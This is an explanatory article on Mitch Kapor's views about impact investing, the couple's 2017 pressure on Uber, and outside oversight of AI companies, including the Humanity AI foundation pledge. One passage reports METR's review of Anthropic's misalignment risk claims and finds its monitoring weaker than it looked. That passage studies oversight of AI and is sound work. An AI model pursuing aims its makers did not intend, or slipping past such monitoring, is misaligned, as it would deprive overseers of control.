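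Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation, which funds anti-poverty work, has made a similar case since 2012. In *There Is No Such Thing as Impact Investing* (2025), he argued that real change often requires accepting less than a market return. Starr is especially concerned with poor countries, where the conditions that keep people poor also make it hard to build a business. He thinks investors who are serious about impact there should offer cheap loans, generous terms and even grants.

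ImpactAlpha's *Beyond the myth of impact investing* agrees with Starr that a reliable "win-win" is a fiction, and adds that a company that depends on investors who expect full commercial returns may raise prices and serve fewer of the people it set out to help. Kapor Capital has seen such pressure itself. Its 2019 report describes investors who pushed founders to drop their social mission and forced some out of their own companies.

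Kapor answers the general charge by arguing that inequality creates bargains. If bias leads investors to overlook talented founders and large groups of customers, an investor without that bias can earn more by backing them. He suspects that the belief in a trade-off partly reflects the same prejudice. His argument is plausible for software, which costs little to supply to each extra customer. It works less well for a service that remains expensive to provide to people who can't pay, because the obstacle there is cost rather than investors' judgement.

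The couple could also be more patient than many investors. Axios described Kapor Capital in 2019 as more like a family office, which manages a wealthy family's own money, so no outside investors were pressing it for quick results. Kapor Klein said at the time that many of the firm's companies found it many times harder to raise further money.

A gap-closing company that earns full returns may still depend on outside subsidy. PreK12 Plaza, the homework-translation company, sold its product to schools that paid with federal Title I money. Its investors could seek ordinary returns because taxpayers paid for a product that poor families could not afford.

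## Why does Mitch Kapor doubt that AI companies can regulate themselves, and what does he propose?

Kapor expects self-regulation by large AI companies to fail because they have too much wealth and power to gain. He made this argument on 4 December 2025 in an interview on The Road to Accountable AI, a podcast by Kevin Werbach, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. According to the episode description, he means companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

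Kapor also repeated a criticism he had made of Kurzweil in 2002, that technologists are too optimistic about technology, expecting it to solve human problems and underestimating its downsides. He sees AI as a massive wave of disruptive innovation, and therefore as a chance to avoid the mistakes made with social media and the early internet. He doubts that AI companies will restrain themselves, so he wants outsiders to pressure and oversee them.

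An over-optimistic executive may change course on seeing evidence of harm, but a bad incentive persists even when everyone in the company understands the harm. For example, a social media company that sells advertising earns more when people stay online longer, even if they sleep worse. If it alone makes its app less absorbing, it loses advertising to its rivals. Likewise, an AI company that delays a model for more testing loses sales to competitors. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. If Kapor is right, those good intentions won't protect either company from this pressure.

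Other guests on the podcast have described commercial reasons for restraint. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, said that his company never copies a person's likeness without permission and checks every video before producing it. These rules have cost it some sales, but he argues that business customers will only buy from a company they trust. Richa Kaul, whose company Complyance helps businesses manage risk, suggested that the security standards customers demand often matter more in practice than government regulation.

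Customers can push AI companies to act responsibly when they would otherwise be harmed themselves. A bank, for example, will insist that an AI supplier protect its data. But it has less reason to care whether the supplier's hiring software treats rejected applicants fairly, and no single customer will pay much to reduce a risk to the whole public. Kapor's argument against relying on self-regulation is therefore strongest for harms that fall mainly on people other than the customer.

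### What happened when the couple tried to change Uber

Kapor and Kapor Klein had spent years trying to influence a powerful technology company from the inside. Kapor invested in Uber's first funding round in 2010, before the couple committed to gap-closing investing. He recalled in Masters of Scale's *Better metrics for better culture, part 2* that he knew Garrett Camp, a co-founder, and thought that summoning a ride by phone could change transport. Travis Kalanick, later the chief executive, was then just another investor. Kapor says he would have analysed the deal differently if Kalanick had been an executive.

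The couple thought that Uber's service closed some gaps. Kapor Klein recalled Black passengers saying that taxis wouldn't stop for them and that they could finally get a safe ride home. The benefit to drivers was less clear. Kapor told the technology site Vator that drivers "continue to be squeezed" as Uber and Lyft competed for customers with deep discounts.

Uber's executives often asked Kapor Klein for advice, but she told Masters of Scale that they "followed exactly none" of it. She gave a talk on hidden bias at Uber in early 2015, and Emil Michael, a senior executive, began calling Kapor's mobile at weekends to speak to her about the latest crisis.

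On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former Uber engineer, published a blog post alleging harassment, discrimination and retaliation at the company. The next day Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, both partners at Covington & Burling, to review its workplace, according to the law firm's *Covington Recommendations re Uber* (2018). Kapor and Kapor Klein published an open letter to Uber's board and investors on 23 February, according to a Fortune (2017) report that day.

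In the Kapor Center's *An Open Letter to The Uber Board and Investors*, Mitch Kapor and Freada Kapor Klein wrote that they had "hit a dead end" in trying to influence the company quietly. Uber had responded to earlier scandals with an all-hands meeting, an apology and a promise to change, then gone back to business as usual. Its investors had stayed silent, as investors in successful companies usually do.

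The couple also objected to Uber's choice of investigators. Holder and his firm had been lobbying for Uber on driver background checks since at least June 2016. Arianna Huffington, another member of the team, sat on Uber's board, and the third member, the head of human resources, reported to Kalanick's executive team. The couple said they respected Holder and Huffington but doubted that this group could produce an accurate analysis or tough recommendations.

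Kapor Klein said in NPR's *The Investor Who Took On Uber, And Silicon Valley* (2017) that other investors retaliated by warning Kapor Capital's most promising companies that the couple would turn on them too. The investor Jason Calacanis told NPR that shareholders should speak with one voice, because a company under public attack has to deal with the attack as well as the original problem. He also thought that building Uber took a hard-charging chief executive, and that the company could wait to address its culture until it had won a decent share of the market.

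The couple had already tried private advice for years, which weakens Calacanis's first objection. His second is close to what Kapor fears in AI, where a company that delays restraint until it has won will by then have more power to resist it.

The investigation was tougher than the couple had predicted. It ended in sweeping recommendations on Uber's culture and leadership, according to Xconomy's *Letter To Uber Staff*, and in June the company agreed to wide-ranging changes. Kalanick took leave that month, and a group of major investors soon forced him to resign as chief executive, according to Gizmodo. Benchmark, a large Uber investor, later told the company's staff that it should have sued him sooner.

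The couple then softened their tone, saying that Uber deserved "some room" to work on itself. Kapor Klein told Business Insider that the company could change the whole technology sector if it carried out the reforms rigorously. In 2023 Kapor still criticized the old Uber, telling Ledbetter in *Mitch and Freada Kapor Want to Help Startup Investors Do Well* that the culture had been "completely out of control and toxic to women". He traced this to what happened after Kalanick took charge, so he did not think he had missed it when he invested. If he is right, checking a founder's values at the start gives investors little protection once the company has grown and its leaders have changed.

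Nobody can say how much the letter contributed. Fowler had already gone public, and investors with larger stakes removed Kalanick without any new law, so Uber's history is better evidence for publicity and shareholder pressure than for regulation. Uber's problems were also easier to expose than an AI company's, because Fowler could describe what had happened to her. Someone who uses a language model usually can't tell how it might behave in more dangerous circumstances. Outsiders need access to the company's systems and records to find out.

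### How the argument has fared in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders this kind of access in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could work there with much the same access as employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), these organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

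These evaluators are more independent than the team that investigated Uber, because none of them sits on the board or reports to the executives of the company being evaluated. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose them and agreed to the terms voluntarily.

METR has used its independence to criticise Anthropic. In October it reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend). METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

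In November METR published a second assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but withholding the evidence also suits a company with competitors, and the public can't check which reason mattered more. Anthropic did let METR publish harsh criticism, which counts against the idea that companies will accept no restraint. But it kept control of the most useful facts, as Kapor's argument would lead us to expect.

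Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not want to rely on voluntary measures either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for a law requiring the leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he accepts a good part of Kapor's case by asking for binding rules.

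Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies bending public rules to their own advantage. Anthropic can afford to comply with demanding rules, while a new rival might not be able to. Most of the small companies that Kapor Capital funds would be exempt, since few of them train the most advanced models, but the rules would apply to anyone trying to compete directly with Anthropic.

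Some supporters of regulation are also suspicious when AI companies ask for it. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, says the evidence shows that self-regulation doesn't work. But she has noticed that OpenAI asks for rules on artificial general intelligence, or on models above some threshold, which would leave out everything it already sells. She thinks technology companies support some measures to head off bolder ones.

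Sacks's objection is a reason to look closely at who writes the rules, but it is a weak defence of self-regulation, because a company that would bend public rules in its favour could bend private ones more easily.

People in the industry have also spent heavily to prevent regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections), started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By October 2026 it was in serious trouble and had reported no new donations for the latest quarter. Committees that favour AI safety had meanwhile become a major source of campaign money, so its decline was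 not a victory of public opinion over money.

Government officials have also applied pressure. That same month eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. They applied a lesson from social media by modelling their suit on a consumer-protection case between New Mexico and Meta, the owner of Facebook. A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, also held its first meeting. Hashim and Irwin report that it assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report AI incidents. Michael is the former Uber executive who used to call Kapor Klein at weekends.

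Neither founder is known to have commented publicly on these events. Their only known statement in 2026 that touches on AI is the January article about endowments.

### What Kapor wants foundations to do

Kapor's more specific proposals are for philanthropy. He told Werbach that foundations need to understand AI and build technical capacity, and noted that some have hired chief technology officers. A foundation without such staff would struggle to judge whether a proposed audit could detect bias, or whether a company's safety claim meant anything. He also believes that carefully chosen projects can make a difference without matching what the major AI companies invest. This is plausible because scrutiny costs far less than building models, and Fowler's blog post, for example, cost almost nothing.

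Kapor sits on the steering committee of Humanity AI, the largest effort he has joined. It announced its five-year, $500 million pledge on 14 October 2025, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Omidyar Network and the MacArthur Foundation co-chair it. The other members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million* describes the aim as reducing wealthy developers' control over AI.

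Members must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation says most of the work involves "aligned" grants, which members make from their own budgets, and grants from a separate pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

The pledge comes to $100 million a year, or $10 million per member on average, though the members probably don't contribute equally. The Ford Foundation alone has an endowment of $16 billion. If it gives away the usual 5 percent, it spends $800 million a year, eight times the whole initiative's annual budget.

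It is hard to tell how much of the pledge is additional money. The Kapor Foundation had already joined the $200 million AI pledge of November 2023. The founders of Humanity AI promised new investments, but their launch announcements don't say what the members would have spent on AI anyway.

The pooled fund announced its first grants on 12 May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The fullest list of grants is in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations, including AI Now and Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a programme that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities can influence AI. The fund set aside the remaining $10 million for an open call.

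The MacArthur Foundation separately announced $10 million in aligned grants, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists reporting on AI. AI Now and the Pulitzer Center also receive money from the pooled fund.

Only part of the pooled money funds the pressure on AI companies that Kapor has in mind. AI Now, TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology press for stronger rules or hold companies to account, and journalists supported by the Pulitzer Center may uncover what companies would rather hide. Kinfolk Tech instead uses art and technology to explore how people remember the past, and the Partnership on AI brings companies and their critics together.

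The open call is further from Kapor's concern with OpenAI and Anthropic. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited proposals by 21 October in education, labour and culture, but not in security or democracy. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and could pay for workers to campaign for enforceable standards on workplace AI, or for audits of whether a system works as intended. The call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote their adoption or do research without community action.

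The AI industry can easily outspend all this, including on causes that look similar. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced that the foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had given $50 million to 163 community organisations in a single round. The recipients can spend the money as they choose and don't have to use OpenAI's products. Even so, an organisation that hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the company.

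| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, all ten members | $100 million a year on average | Five years |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund, announced so far | $18 million | 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation's community grants | $50 million | 2026 round |
| Leading the Future's starting money | More than $100 million | 2025 |
| Data-centre-related investment worldwide | About $4 trillion | To 2030 |

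The last figure is the International Energy Agency's forecast, which Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026. It covers more than AI companies, so the comparison is rough, but it comes to about $8,000 for every dollar in Humanity AI's pledge. Kapor is right that critics don't need to match this. Leading the Future is a more relevant comparison because it competes with Humanity AI's grantees for influence over the same politicians. Leading the Future began with as much money as Humanity AI plans to spend in a year on all five of its areas. Foundations can't respond the same way because US law bars them from taking part in election campaigns.

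### Who holds the foundations to account?

When Humanity AI launched, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, said that the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies". The ten foundations behind it are also a small group that nobody elected. Most of their boards choose their own successors, and they have no customers to lose. US law requires them to publish tax returns and spend a minimum amount each year, but they are largely free to choose which causes to fund. Several also owe their wealth to the technology industry: Kapor's fortune began with Lotus, Omidyar's came from eBay, and Packard's came from Hewlett-Packard.

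A foundation's mistakes usually do less damage than an AI company's, because a bad grant wastes money while a faulty model can harm millions of users, and foundations can't force anyone to follow their advice. But if their grantees succeed in shaping the law, the public will have reason to ask who chose those grantees and why. Humanity AI's open call partly addresses this concern because it is for projects in which the people most affected set the goals, though the foundations still decided which subjects were eligible and how much money to offer.

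Finally, Kapor told Werbach that his generation should empower younger leaders in technology and philanthropy and give up its seats at the table. He and Kapor Klein did this when they handed over Kapor Capital in 2022, though he has kept a seat at Humanity AI.
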